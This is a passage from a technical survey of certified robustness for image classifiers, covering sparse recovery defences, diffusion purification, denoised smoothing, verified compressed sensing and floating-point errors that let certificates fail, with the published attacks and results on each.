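| 8 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 22 |
| 14 | 113 |

Keeping more waves shrinks the tail but increases the multiple. With 14 waves, even a tail of 0.1 would give a bound of 11. With clipping, however, changing one pixel moves the image by at most 1 in ℓ2 distance, so a classifier with a certified ℓ2 radius above 1 at the clean image would withstand every one-pixel attack without any recovery.

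For the 40 waves that Bafna and colleagues used, this bound doesn't apply at all, but Dhaliwal and Hambrook's weaker guarantee does if c = 2 and the attacker changes only one pixel. Its bound is 20.7 times the sum of the tail and the size of the pixel change. With a change of up to 1, that gives

δ = 20.7 × (tail + 1)

For one MNIST network, balls of this size contain adversarial examples for nearly every image. Dhaliwal and Hambrook attacked the network, which was trained on both original and compressed images, with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Perturbations with an average length of 1.35 reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 0.9%. A misclassified image at that distance from x is at most tail + 1.35 from u, which is well inside the ball.

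An attacker may still be unable to make the recovery map output any of these images. The map returns only sums of 40 waves, and an image from an ordinary ℓ2 attack generally isn't one. A one-pixel attacker may also be unable to steer the map to a particular sum of 40 waves. The ball only bounds where r can be, and the defence fails only if the classifier is wrong at a value of r that some permitted attack produces.

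### Random starting points

Dhaliwal and Hambrook repeat the suggestion to start the recovery algorithm at random. A random start adds little, because the starting estimates affect only one term of the error bound in their convergence theorem, and that term shrinks by a constant factor in every round. In Bafna and colleagues' version, the factor is one half, so after 30 rounds the term is about a billionth of its original size.

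The rest of the bound depends on the tail, so two runs with different starting points might end as much as 2δ apart. But if both runs settle on the same k waves and the same t pixels, they converge to the same image. If their estimates of the pixel changes differ by a list d, their next coefficient estimates differ only by the effect of d on the k selected waves. By the uncertainty principle, this effect has length at most √(ckt/n)·‖d‖. The same factor bounds the difference when the runs go from coefficients back to pixel changes. The factor is below 0.2 whenever the theorem's condition holds, so the difference soon disappears.

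This happens with the four-pixel image (2, 2, 2, 2.4) from the previous section, where the coefficient estimate settled at 4.27 after the attack. If we start the algorithm with a coefficient of 20 instead of 0, it first identifies the wrong pixel as the attacked one but still ends at 4.27.

A defender could keep more of the randomness by stopping after a few rounds, but the same unfinished term would make the recovery less accurate and increase δ. Random starts can also lead to different results when two coefficients are almost tied, but an attacker would have no reason to use such a tie if it made the attack less reliable.

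A defence isn't safe just because its output stays random. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws and look for a perturbation that works for most of them, a technique called expectation over transformation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues also circumvented ME-Net, which they describe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* as conceptually similar to Bafna and colleagues' defence but randomized.

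Attackers who can submit an image repeatedly may not need to alter it at all. One randomized classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could break it by sending the same image until it made a mistake. If an attack from a random start found an adversarial example in only 1% of runs, 300 runs would find at least one with a probability of 95%.

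### Rare inputs can be close

The randomization argument also assumes that a small number of adversarial examples is harmless, but in high dimension a set can occupy almost none of a ball's volume and still come close to its centre.

If a flat decision boundary lies 0.2 from the centre of a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in an MNIST image), only about one part in 10⁸ of the ball's volume lies beyond the boundary. This is because a random point's position in the ball, measured perpendicular to the boundary, approximately follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√786, or 0.036, so the boundary is 5.6 standard deviations from the centre. Someone testing random points would need about a hundred million to find one beyond the boundary, but an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary finds one just past 0.2.

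Volume in 784 dimensions is also the wrong measure for recovered images, because a set that is negligible in the whole ball can take up a substantial part of the region where these images lie. If the recovery map selects the same 40 waves as the clean image, r can differ from u only in those 40 coefficients, so it lies in a 40-dimensional slice of the ball. In 40 dimensions, a flat boundary at a distance of 0.2 cuts off about 10% of the volume. The boundary may be further away within the slice than in the full space, since its nearest point may involve other waves.

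Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, measured how common successful perturbations are. They found that the set of adversarial examples within an ℓ2 ball around an image is far too small to estimate by random sampling. Instead, they measured how far an attacker would have to turn from a random direction to find a successful perturbation of a fixed length. Adversarial sparsity is the average of this angle over 100 random directions for each image, and a larger value suggests fewer adversarial examples.

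In the example above, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and an attacker using perturbations of length 1 has to turn about 12 degrees from that direction to cross the boundary. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 0.5, Olivier and Raj measured an average angle of about 10 degrees (0.18 radians) for an undefended network. For networks trained on adversarial examples, the average was about 30 to 34 degrees on the images where an attack still succeeded. Adversarial examples around the undefended network are thus too rare to find by chance, but almost every direction is within a small angle of one.

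Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every image. Its accuracy under a strong attack would still be 0%, because one remaining perturbation per image is enough. They found something similar in real defences. JPEG compression, which also relies on the cosine transform, made successful ℓ∞ perturbations rarer, but accuracy under attack was still 0%. Starting from a random pattern of maximal changes, an attacker had to control about 81 of the 3,072 colour values on average, compared with 57 without the defence. For ℓ2 perturbations, JPEG compression did not improve even this measure.

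They argue that such partial protection may be useful where perturbations are harder to craft than on research datasets, or in combination with other defences. But partial protection doesn't support a claim of robustness to worst-case attackers, which Bafna and colleagues wanted.

### Does high dimension make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Several theorems show that, for some kinds of data, almost every input is close to an error. If these theorems applied to images in general, there would be little hope of finding recovery balls without adversarial examples. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) divides such results into those that start from the errors a particular classifier makes on ordinary inputs and those that apply to every possible classifier.

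*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) studied the first kind on artificial data. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere each input is on. Suppose it is wrong on one in a thousand points of the inner sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, among all sets of a given size on a sphere, a round cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it. In 784 dimensions, half of all points on the sphere lie within about 0.11 of a cap that covers a thousandth of it. So whatever shape the set of errors has, at least half of all points on the inner sphere are within that distance of an error, although two random points on it are typically 1.41 apart. If the errors cover only one part in 10⁸, the distance is still 0.2.

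This argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for these spheres from a modest amount of data, but it also reports that standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on them in high dimension. The vulnerability on this dataset therefore comes from the trained classifiers, not from the task.

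Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results of the second kind. They considered data on a sphere and in a cube, the natural shape for images because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum. They showed that most inputs have adversarial examples under any classifier, provided that the data are not too concentrated. For two classes on a sphere in n dimensions, the share of the smaller class that has an adversarial example within distance ε is at least

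1 − αβ·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here α is the class's highest density, and β is a constant that depends on n. Their product is roughly how many times denser the class's peak is than an even spread over the sphere. With n = 784 and ε = 0.2, the exponential is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the peak is at most a thousand times denser than an even spread, more than 99.9% of the class's members have an adversarial example within 0.2. If the peak is ten million times denser, the formula gives a negative number and proves nothing.

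High-dimensional data easily reach densities of ten million. A class spread evenly over a box in 784 dimensions, with sides just 2% shorter than the full cube's, is already over seven million times denser than an even spread over the cube. (The cube has its own bound, so this comparison shows only how quickly density grows.) Real digits fill far less of the cube, since almost any random set of pixel values looks like static.

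Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turned this observation into a theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If some classifier withstands ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on nearly all inputs, at least one class must have nearly all its members in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the input dimension and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because those inputs must lie at least ε inside their class's region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.9 leaves only about 10⁻³⁶ of its volume.

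Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues also prove the converse under a stronger condition. A robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated in its own region and other classes rarely come within 2ε of that region. They cite human vision, and the certified accuracy that existing methods achieve on image datasets, as signs that natural images are concentrated. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to find the robust classifier. It is consistent with the result of Shafahi and colleagues, which assumes that the data are spread out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the sphere results a warning about geometry and not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

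None of these theorems determines whether a particular recovery ball contains an adversarial example. The isoperimetric argument applies within a single ball, but only if the classifier makes errors there. If a classifier is wrong on one part in 10⁸ of a recovery ball in 784 dimensions, at least half of the ball's points are within about 0.2δ of an error. The centre could be further from an error, since the errors might all lie in a thin layer at the surface.

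### How the defence was broken

Tramèr and colleagues tested the claims that the defence can't be differentiated and that it protects the network. The first claim was wrong, because hard thresholding is linear as long as the same entries of a list remain the largest. The gradient passes through the kept entries unchanged and is zero for the rest. The choice of entries changes only at ties, which an attack almost never hits exactly. The algorithm's other steps are additions, subtractions and cosine transforms, which are also differentiable.

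Tramèr and colleagues placed Bafna and colleagues' implementation of the recovery algorithm in front of the network and treated the two as a single function. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's unmodified ℓ0 attack on it. The attack alternates between adjusting the image by gradient descent, here for up to 500 steps, and restoring the original values of pixels it doesn't need to change. On MNIST, the median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network.

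Bafna and colleagues ran the same attack against the network alone. The recovery step gave no measurable protection against an attacker who took it into account.

A recovery step that really couldn't be differentiated would not have helped much either. Attackers can run such a step normally, then calculate the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. This approximation often works well for steps that remove noise from an image.

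This evaluation refutes the defence's empirical robustness but doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, which doesn't apply at that budget. With 40 waves and 14.8 altered pixels, kt is about 592, roughly 40 times the limit for c = 2 and 80 times the limit for c = 4. There is no proven δ in this case, and the misclassified images may lie far from the clean, compressed ones, so the attack doesn't show an adversarial example inside a guaranteed recovery ball. The attack also targeted the published algorithm, which starts from zeros, so it is only indirect evidence about random starts.

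### An experiment that would settle it

For the 40-wave setting, the only proven δ is so large that the ball almost always contains adversarial examples. The question is more interesting for a smaller δ, and it then depends on the network. Someone with a trained classifier could answer it as follows:

1. Choose k and t so that the recovery theorem holds, train the network on images with k waves, and check that it is still accurate.
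2. For each test image, calculate the compressed copy u and the bound δ, using explicit constants.
3. Run a complete verifier on the ball of radius δ around u. If it proves the ball safe, the whole defence has a certificate for that image.
4. If the verifier returns a counterexample, ask a person whether it still shows the same digit. If it does, and the classifier was right at u, it is an adversarial example within the recovery bound.
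5. Find out whether an attacker can make use of it by attacking the recovery map and the network together, with a budget of t pixels.

For one altered pixel, step 5 can use exhaustive search. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are only 784 × 255 = 199,920 ways to change one pixel. Running the defence on all of them would show whether any one-pixel attack on that image works, for any number of waves and independently of the theorem. For three pixels, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, which is too many to test, so the defender would need the proof.

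Step 3 could also be made less demanding by excluding adversarial examples that the recovery map can never output. The recovered image is always a sum of k waves, so the verifier could take k coefficients as its input and treat the inverse cosine transform as an extra linear layer in front of the network. It would have to repeat this for every set of waves that the map might select.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook came close to running part of this experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 125 by 125 pixels, kept 275 waves per colour channel and used an attack that changes a single pixel. This meets the theorem's condition if c = 2, although the proven bound is then 81 times the tail. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 0%, and recovery brought it back to 71.8%. But the attack targeted the network without the recovery step, as in Bafna and colleagues' tests. The remaining loss of 5.6 percentage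 points might come from compression alone or from recovered images on the wrong side of a decision boundary. None of the papers by Dhaliwal and Hambrook, Bafna and colleagues, or Tramèr and colleagues reports a search of the recovery balls themselves.

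## Can a learned denoiser turn recovery into a certificate?

The wave-based recovery map relies only on the fact that a few waves capture most of each image. A neural network can use much more of an image's structure. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are an obvious candidate because developers train them to remove noise from images. Researchers have placed them in front of classifiers in two ways. Diffusion purification has a proven distance bound, but that bound can't certify a prediction. Denoised smoothing certifies predictions without needing a distance bound.

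### Purifying an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a defence called DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with a diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's small perturbation, and the diffusion model then rebuilds a plausible photograph from what is left. The defender doesn't need to retrain the classifier or know which norm the attacker uses. The main setting is the amount of noise, which must be enough to drown out the attack without erasing the object. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose a noise level that takes 100 denoising steps to undo.

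The first theorem shows that adding noise makes the distribution of attacked images more similar to that of clean ones. Because this result concerns whole collections of images, a second theorem is needed to describe where any single purified image ends up.

### The distance bound, term by term

Let x be a clean image with d pixel values, e the attacker's perturbation and r the purified image. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, relative to the image. With probability at least 1 − q over the random noise, Nie and colleagues show that

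‖r − x‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₂ + σC + γS

- **‖e‖₂** is the length of the attack. It appears in full, as if purification removed none of it.
- **σC** covers the random noise. DiffPure adds noise before denoising and again during it, because each denoising step has a random part. The factor C = √(2d + 4√(d ln(1/q)) + 4 ln(1/q)) is slightly larger than √(2d), the typical length of the combined noise when σ = 1.
- **γS** covers the diffusion model's corrections. At each step the model computes a score, a vector that points towards more probable images. The theorem assumes that no score is longer than S/2. The factor γ = ½ ln(1 + σ²) depends only on the amount of noise.

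For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and q = 0.001, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an attack with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. C is 82, so the noise term is 8.2. If the model estimates the noise accurately, its score has a length of about √d/σ, or 550, when denoising begins, so γS is at least 5.5. These three terms add up to a bound of about 15, roughly nine times the length of the attack.

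The bound is this loose because the proof adds up lengths with the triangle inequality. The model's corrections are supposed to point against the noise and cancel it, but the proof has to allow for the case where they point the same way. (The proof also overlooks that the denoising process slightly magnifies corrections made early on. Accounting for this changes γS to (exp(γ) − 1)S, which makes little difference at this noise level.)

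A tighter estimate of the noise terms wouldn't turn this into a useful certificate. To apply the composition argument from the previous section, we would need a classifier whose certified radius at x exceeds the bound. But the bound is never smaller than ‖e‖₂, so that classifier would already withstand the attack without purification. The bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise, in which case DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged.

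### Purified images are further from the clean ones

DiffPure usually doesn't bring attacked images closer to the originals, so no proof could show that it does. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the ℓ2 distance to the clean image before and after purification. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, it rose from 1.08 to 3.64, or to 2.81 with a sampler that adds no random noise in its denoising steps. A measure of visual similarity also got worse, and the distance grew on ImageNet and for perturbations made of random noise.

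Liu and Wei found that the random noise largely determines where the purified image ends up, which explains why purification helps. When they purified the same clean image repeatedly, the results lay about 3.3 from their average. When they fixed the noise and varied the input, inputs spread at a distance of about 1.0 ended up only 0.24 from their average. With the same noise, a clean image and a slightly perturbed one therefore end up in nearly the same place, although that place is not the clean image.

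This compression could in principle support a certificate. If the purifier provably shrank all distances by a factor of four for every setting of the noise, a certified radius of R at the purified image would become 4R at the input. However, Liu and Wei measured typical perturbations, while an attacker looks for the direction that the purifier compresses least. Their analysis suggests that this direction leads to other natural images, because purification largely preserves such changes and mainly compresses those that make an image look unnatural.

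### Accuracy under stronger attacks

DiffPure has no certificate, so the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255, while the classifier alone fell to 0%. Their attack targeted the whole system, including the purifier. Following gradients through 100 runs of a diffusion model needs a lot of memory, so they calculated the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which in practice gives only an approximation.

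Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoid the approximation. Their program saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step, then reruns one step at a time as it works backwards to find the gradient. This takes more computation but gives exact gradients with little memory.

The measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 has changed with re-evaluation. Liu and Wei summarise several of the re-evaluations, including one from *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified purifier.

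| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, approximate gradients | 70.6% |
| First re-evaluation with full gradients | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, full gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradients | 42.8% |
| Attacker who also knows the random noise | 16.8% |

The last figure, 16.8%, describes an easier task for the attacker, who can tailor the perturbation to one known draw of the noise. A defender who draws fresh noise for each input prevents this, so the figure isn't an estimate of accuracy in deployment. But it suggests that much of the remaining robustness depends on the randomness. Nie and colleagues had found that a version with deterministic denoising reached only 39.9% in their own tests, and took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier. Liu and Wei argue that randomness mostly makes it harder for attackers to find good gradients,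 even when they average over many draws.

Randomness also makes it hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded, since the same image may fool the system on one run and not on the next. Du and colleagues therefore average the classifier's scores over 50 purifications of each attacked image. Under an earlier attack called DiffAttack, this raised the measured accuracy from 55.5% to 61.6%, so some of that attack's apparent successes had depended on chance. Under their own attack, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. The same method reduced accuracy to 35.3% for a purifier with a different diffusion model, and to 6.1% for one built on an energy-based model, another kind of image generator.

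*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier calculated gradients through a simpler stand-in network and left accuracy at 69%, which the paper attributes to useless gradients. A second attack started from 64 correctly classified images and reduced accuracy to about 28%. It took two days on two A100 processors, which helps explain why weak evaluations of these defences persisted for so long. More recent papers use stronger tests. For example, *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its own purifier with exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 random draws.

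DiffPure is still much better than the wave-based defence, which gave no measurable protection once the attacker took it into account. But 42.8% is only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, and each improvement in attacks has lowered that limit.

### Certifying the denoiser and classifier together

Like randomized smoothing, DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise. A defender could purify many noisy copies of an input, classify them, and take a majority vote. The smoothing theorem would then apply, because it holds for any base classifier, including a randomized one. With σ = 0.1 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified ℓ2 radius would be 0.38. This doesn't cover the attacks in the table above, which can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

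Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing in 2020 so that defenders could smooth an existing classifier without retraining it on noisy images. They put a denoiser D in front of the classifier f and treated the pair as the base classifier, so the smoothed classifier returns the class that f(D(x + η)) outputs most often, where η is Gaussian noise.

The certified radius depends only on σ and the vote shares, so the proof does not require D(x + η) to be close to x. If D returned the same grey picture for every input, the vote would be unanimous and CERTIFY would return its largest possible radius. The certificate would be valid, since the prediction would be the same everywhere, but on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, that prediction would be wrong for nine images in ten.

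A more ordinary denoiser makes different mistakes on different noisy copies. These mistakes split the vote, which shrinks the radius or makes the procedure abstain. A poor denoiser can therefore reduce the certified radius or accuracy, but it can't invalidate the certificate.

Salman and colleagues tried two goals for training the denoiser, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). One was to minimise the squared distance between the denoised and clean images. The other was to make the classifier classify the denoised image the same way as the clean one, and this worked better.

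In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They matched its noise level to σ and ran it once per noisy copy, instead of denoising in many small steps. A single pass is faster and avoids the errors that build up over many steps.

### When the denoiser misestimates the noise

A diffusion model removes noise by estimating it and subtracting the estimate. If the true noise is σε and the model's estimate is σε̂, the denoised image is

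x + σε − σε̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the estimate therefore stays in the image, multiplied by σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and denoised them. The denoised images were much closer to the clean images than the noisy copies were, but the remaining distance grew with σ. A classifier trained only on clean photographs must then classify images unlike its training data, a problem called covariate shift.

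Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had dealt with this by fine-tuning the classifier on images that they had randomly noised and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on harder cases:

1. Draw random noise for a training image.
2. Change the noise slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising.
3. Add the changed noise to the image, denoise it, and train the classifier to give the result its true label.

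This resembles adversarial training, but the adversary chooses the noise instead of a perturbation of the input. The method changes only the base classifier, so certification works as before.

They tested the method on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001. The table shows certified accuracy by ℓ2 radius. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, trains the network on attacks against the smoothed classifier and uses no denoiser.

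| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, classifier not fine-tuned | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned with random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned with the hardest noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |

Without fine-tuning, the denoiser does badly, which supports the claim that misestimated noise is a serious problem. With the hardest noise, the classifier does better than SmoothAdv at the two larger radii and worse at the two smaller ones. The 2.7-point lead at radius 0.75 could be chance, since the SmoothAdv figures come from its own paper and 500 images leave an uncertainty of a few points. The same pattern is clearer on MNIST. At radius 0.5, the best system with a denoiser certifies 94.6% and the best system without one certifies 98.2%, but at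 radius 1.25 the system with a denoiser does better, certifying 92.0% compared with 88.3%.

For ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier not fine-tuned | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
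| Fine-tuned with the hardest noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

For comparison, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network, which had no denoiser, certified 37% at radius 1.0.

These results, published in September 2025, come from only 100 ImageNet images, so a measured 64% is compatible with a true value between about 54% and 73%. The six figures in each row of the table come from more than one system. The fine-tuned classifier with σ = 0.5 produced the results up to radius 1.5 and was 79% accurate without an attack. The larger radii need σ = 1, which lowers that accuracy to 68%. Each certificate takes 10,000 runs of both networks.

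### Networks that provably recover sparse vectors

Denoised smoothing certifies a classifier without proving that the denoiser recovers the right image. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) prove that a network solves a recovery problem correctly for every allowed input.

Their problem is a small version of the sparse recovery described earlier. An unknown vector x has n entries. Exactly five are non-zero, and each of those lies between 0.5 and 1. The network receives m measurements y = Ax, where A is a known matrix and m is smaller than n. For each entry of x, the network has one output, which should be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative otherwise. Once we know which entries are non-zero, we can find their values by solving a small system of linear equations.

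The proof must establish the sign of every output for every allowed vector. With n = 50 there are 2,118,760 ways to choose the five non-zero entries, and infinitely many possible values for each choice. Bunel and colleagues use bound propagation, starting from the whole set of allowed vectors rather than from a box around one image.

This requires the minimum of a weighted sum of the entries over that set, which is easy to calculate. A non-zero entry with a positive weight contributes least at 0.5, and one with a negative weight contributes least at 1. The minimum is the sum of the five smallest contributions. For example, if the weights are 2, 1 and −3 and only one entry may be non-zero, the smallest contributions are 1, 0.5 and −3, so the minimum is −3. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the set according to which entries are non-zero and tries again.

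The verifier proved every property for networks with n = 30, 40 and 50. Verification took between seconds and hours, and longer with fewer measurements. It succeeded with a fixed random matrix A, but was faster when training could also choose A. Verification was harder when some measurements revealed only whether a value exceeded a threshold. The largest problem verified in that version had n = 15, with five ordinary measurements and four threshold measurements.

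For n = 30 and m = 15, Bunel and colleagues also found an allowed vector that basis pursuit, the classical method, recovers incorrectly, while their network provably recovers every allowed vector correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because basis pursuit doesn't use the fact that every non-zero entry is at least 0.5.

If a network like this could repair attacked images, it would solve the problem of large recovery balls. Exact recovery means δ = 0, so the classifier would receive the clean, compressed image and would need no certified radius.

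But the image problem is far larger than any in these experiments. For MNIST, the unknowns are 784 coefficients and 784 possible pixel changes. With 40 waves and one altered pixel, there are about 10⁷⁰ combinations of non-zero entries, although a verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. The allowed vectors also exclude negative values and values below 0.5, whereas an attacker can darken a pixel or change it only slightly. And the measurements contain no noise, while a real image always has fine detail that the 40 waves leave out.

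## When do computing errors put adversarial examples inside a certified ball?

Every proof so far has treated pixels, weights and scores as exact real numbers, but computers round them to a fixed number of digits. Rounding can make a computed radius slightly too large, or make the running network behave differently from the network in the proof. The software that carries out the proof may also contain bugs. In all these cases, a program may certify a ball that contains a counterexample. The counterexample is also an adversarial example if the classifier is right at the centre and the true label is the same at both points.

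### A radius that rounds up

Many networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to about seven significant digits. The linear classifier from the first section has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and its certified radius at (3, 2) is 12/5 = 2.4. The nearest 32-bit number to 2.4 is about 2.4000000954, so a 32-bit program returns a radius that is too large by about one part in 25 million.

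The reported radius exceeds the true radius by enough to allow a counterexample. The boundary point nearest to (3, 2) is (1.56, 0.08). A 32-bit program rounds these coordinates to about 1.5599999428 and 0.0799999982, which puts the point just across the boundary, with an exact score of −0.00000018. The rounded point is 2.4000000358 from (3, 2), which is more than the true radius but less than the reported one.

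In 64-bit arithmetic, the nearest number to 2.4 happens to lie just below it, so the same calculation gives a sound radius.

The classifier's own arithmetic rounds too. If a 32-bit program adds 3x₁ and 4x₂ at the stored point, the sum rounds to exactly 5, and subtracting 5 leaves a score of 0. If another 32-bit program subtracts 5 from 3x₁ before adding 4x₂, it gets −0.00000018. Both programs implement the same formula but give this point different scores, so a proof about the formula doesn't establish what either program returns close to the boundary.

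### Searching the last decimal places

Jin and colleagues turned these small errors into an attack:

1. Find the direction in which the classifier's score falls fastest. For a linear classifier, the weights give this direction. A ReLU network is linear in a small neighbourhood of most inputs, so the attack uses the weights of the local linear piece and updates them as it moves.
2. Move in that direction as far as the certified radius allows.
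3. Try many neighbouring inputs that differ only in their last digits, and check whether one of them changes the prediction without exceeding the radius.

Standard gradient attacks rarely find these points, because rounding errors don't follow the gradient.

Measuring the length of a perturbation also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. In the weak test, the length computed by an ordinary numerical library must not exceed the certified radius. The library may round the length down, so the point could lie just outside the ball. In the strong test, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must not exceed the radius, so passing proves that the point lies inside the ball.

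| Classifier and method | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear MNIST classifiers, exact formula (highest of 45) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons and only positive hidden weights, mixed-integer program | 60.76% | not tested |
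| Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, mixed-integer program | 15.83% | not tested |

The rate for random linear classifiers levels off near 50% as the number of inputs grows, because the computed radius rounds up about half the time. Each of the 45 MNIST classifiers separates two digits. The attack succeeded at least once on 44 of them in the weak test and on 11 in the strong test. For one image of a 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925. A perturbation with a computed length of 333.6087764918924 made the classifier return 0.

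For the neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, measured its distance from the original image, and then used a verifier to try to certify the ball of exactly that radius. On the ordinary network, the mixed-integer solver certified 1,531 of 9,671 such balls (15.83%). Some of these adversarial examples may lie just outside the ball, since this was the weak test. Jin and colleagues also chose each ball to have a known adversarial example at its edge, so the 15.83% doesn't estimate what share of certificates would be false if someone certified ordinary images at a fixed radius.

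### Rounding in the safe direction

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small fixed safety margin from every radius is not enough. They built a linear classifier with tiny weights, and with inputs and a bias of 3.3 billion, for which the radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. The radius was around 10¹⁷, so reducing it by a tiny percentage would have covered this error. But a percentage reduction can also fail, because when large numbers nearly cancel, the rounding error can be as big as the score that remains.

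Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. At every step, the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, and it reports the lower limit of the radius. For 12/5 in 32-bit arithmetic, the limits are about 2.39999986 and 2.40000010, so the program reports 2.39999986. If the formula is sound for real numbers and every operation has an interval version, the reported radius never exceeds the true one.

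With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to 0% in both tests. Jin and colleagues demonstrated the change only for linear classifiers. It also deals only with rounding in calculating the radius, and the running classifier can still round differently at each point in the ball.

### How noise can reveal the original input

In these examples the counterexamples lie at the edge of the ball, but randomized smoothing can fail much further inside. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier for which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the prediction changes at a distance of about 0.8.

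Their construction uses the digits that get lost when a computer adds two numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If we add noise to 8.24 and the result is close to zero, the noise must have been close to −8.24, where the computer can only store multiples of 0.01. The result is therefore also a multiple of 0.01, so it could be 0.12 but never 0.123. If we see 0.123, we know the original number wasn't 8.24.

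There is a simple test for this. Subtract 8.24 from the noisy value, add it back, and check whether the same value returns:

- 0.12 − 8.24 = −8.12, and −8.12 + 8.24 = 0.12. The value passes.
- 0.123 − 8.24 = −8.117, which rounds to −8.12, and −8.12 + 8.24 = 0.12. The value fails.

In exact arithmetic, every value would pass this test. Voráček and Hein's base classifier applies the test for the number 210/255, returning class 1 if the noisy value passes and class 0 otherwise. They used noise with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. At the input 210/255, every copy passed, so the smoothed classifier returned class 1. At the input 0, only 46% passed, so it returned class 0. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, which is within the certified radius of 1.26. That radius came from a cautious confidence bound, and the Clopper–Pearson bound that researchers normally use would have certified 1.9.

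Floating-point rounding can cause this result by breaking an assumption of the smoothing theorem. The 0.1% sampling failure probability doesn't explain it. The theorem assumes that nearby inputs have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so that votes at one input carry information about votes at the other. With rounding, the overlap may still be large for a single number, but the classifier can test thousands of numbers in an image. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein describe a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in any colour value. The chance that a noisy copy of the first could also be a noisy copy of the second is at most about 2 in 10 million, so a sample of 100,000 copies of the first would probably contain none that could have come from the second.

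### A classifier built to earn false certificates

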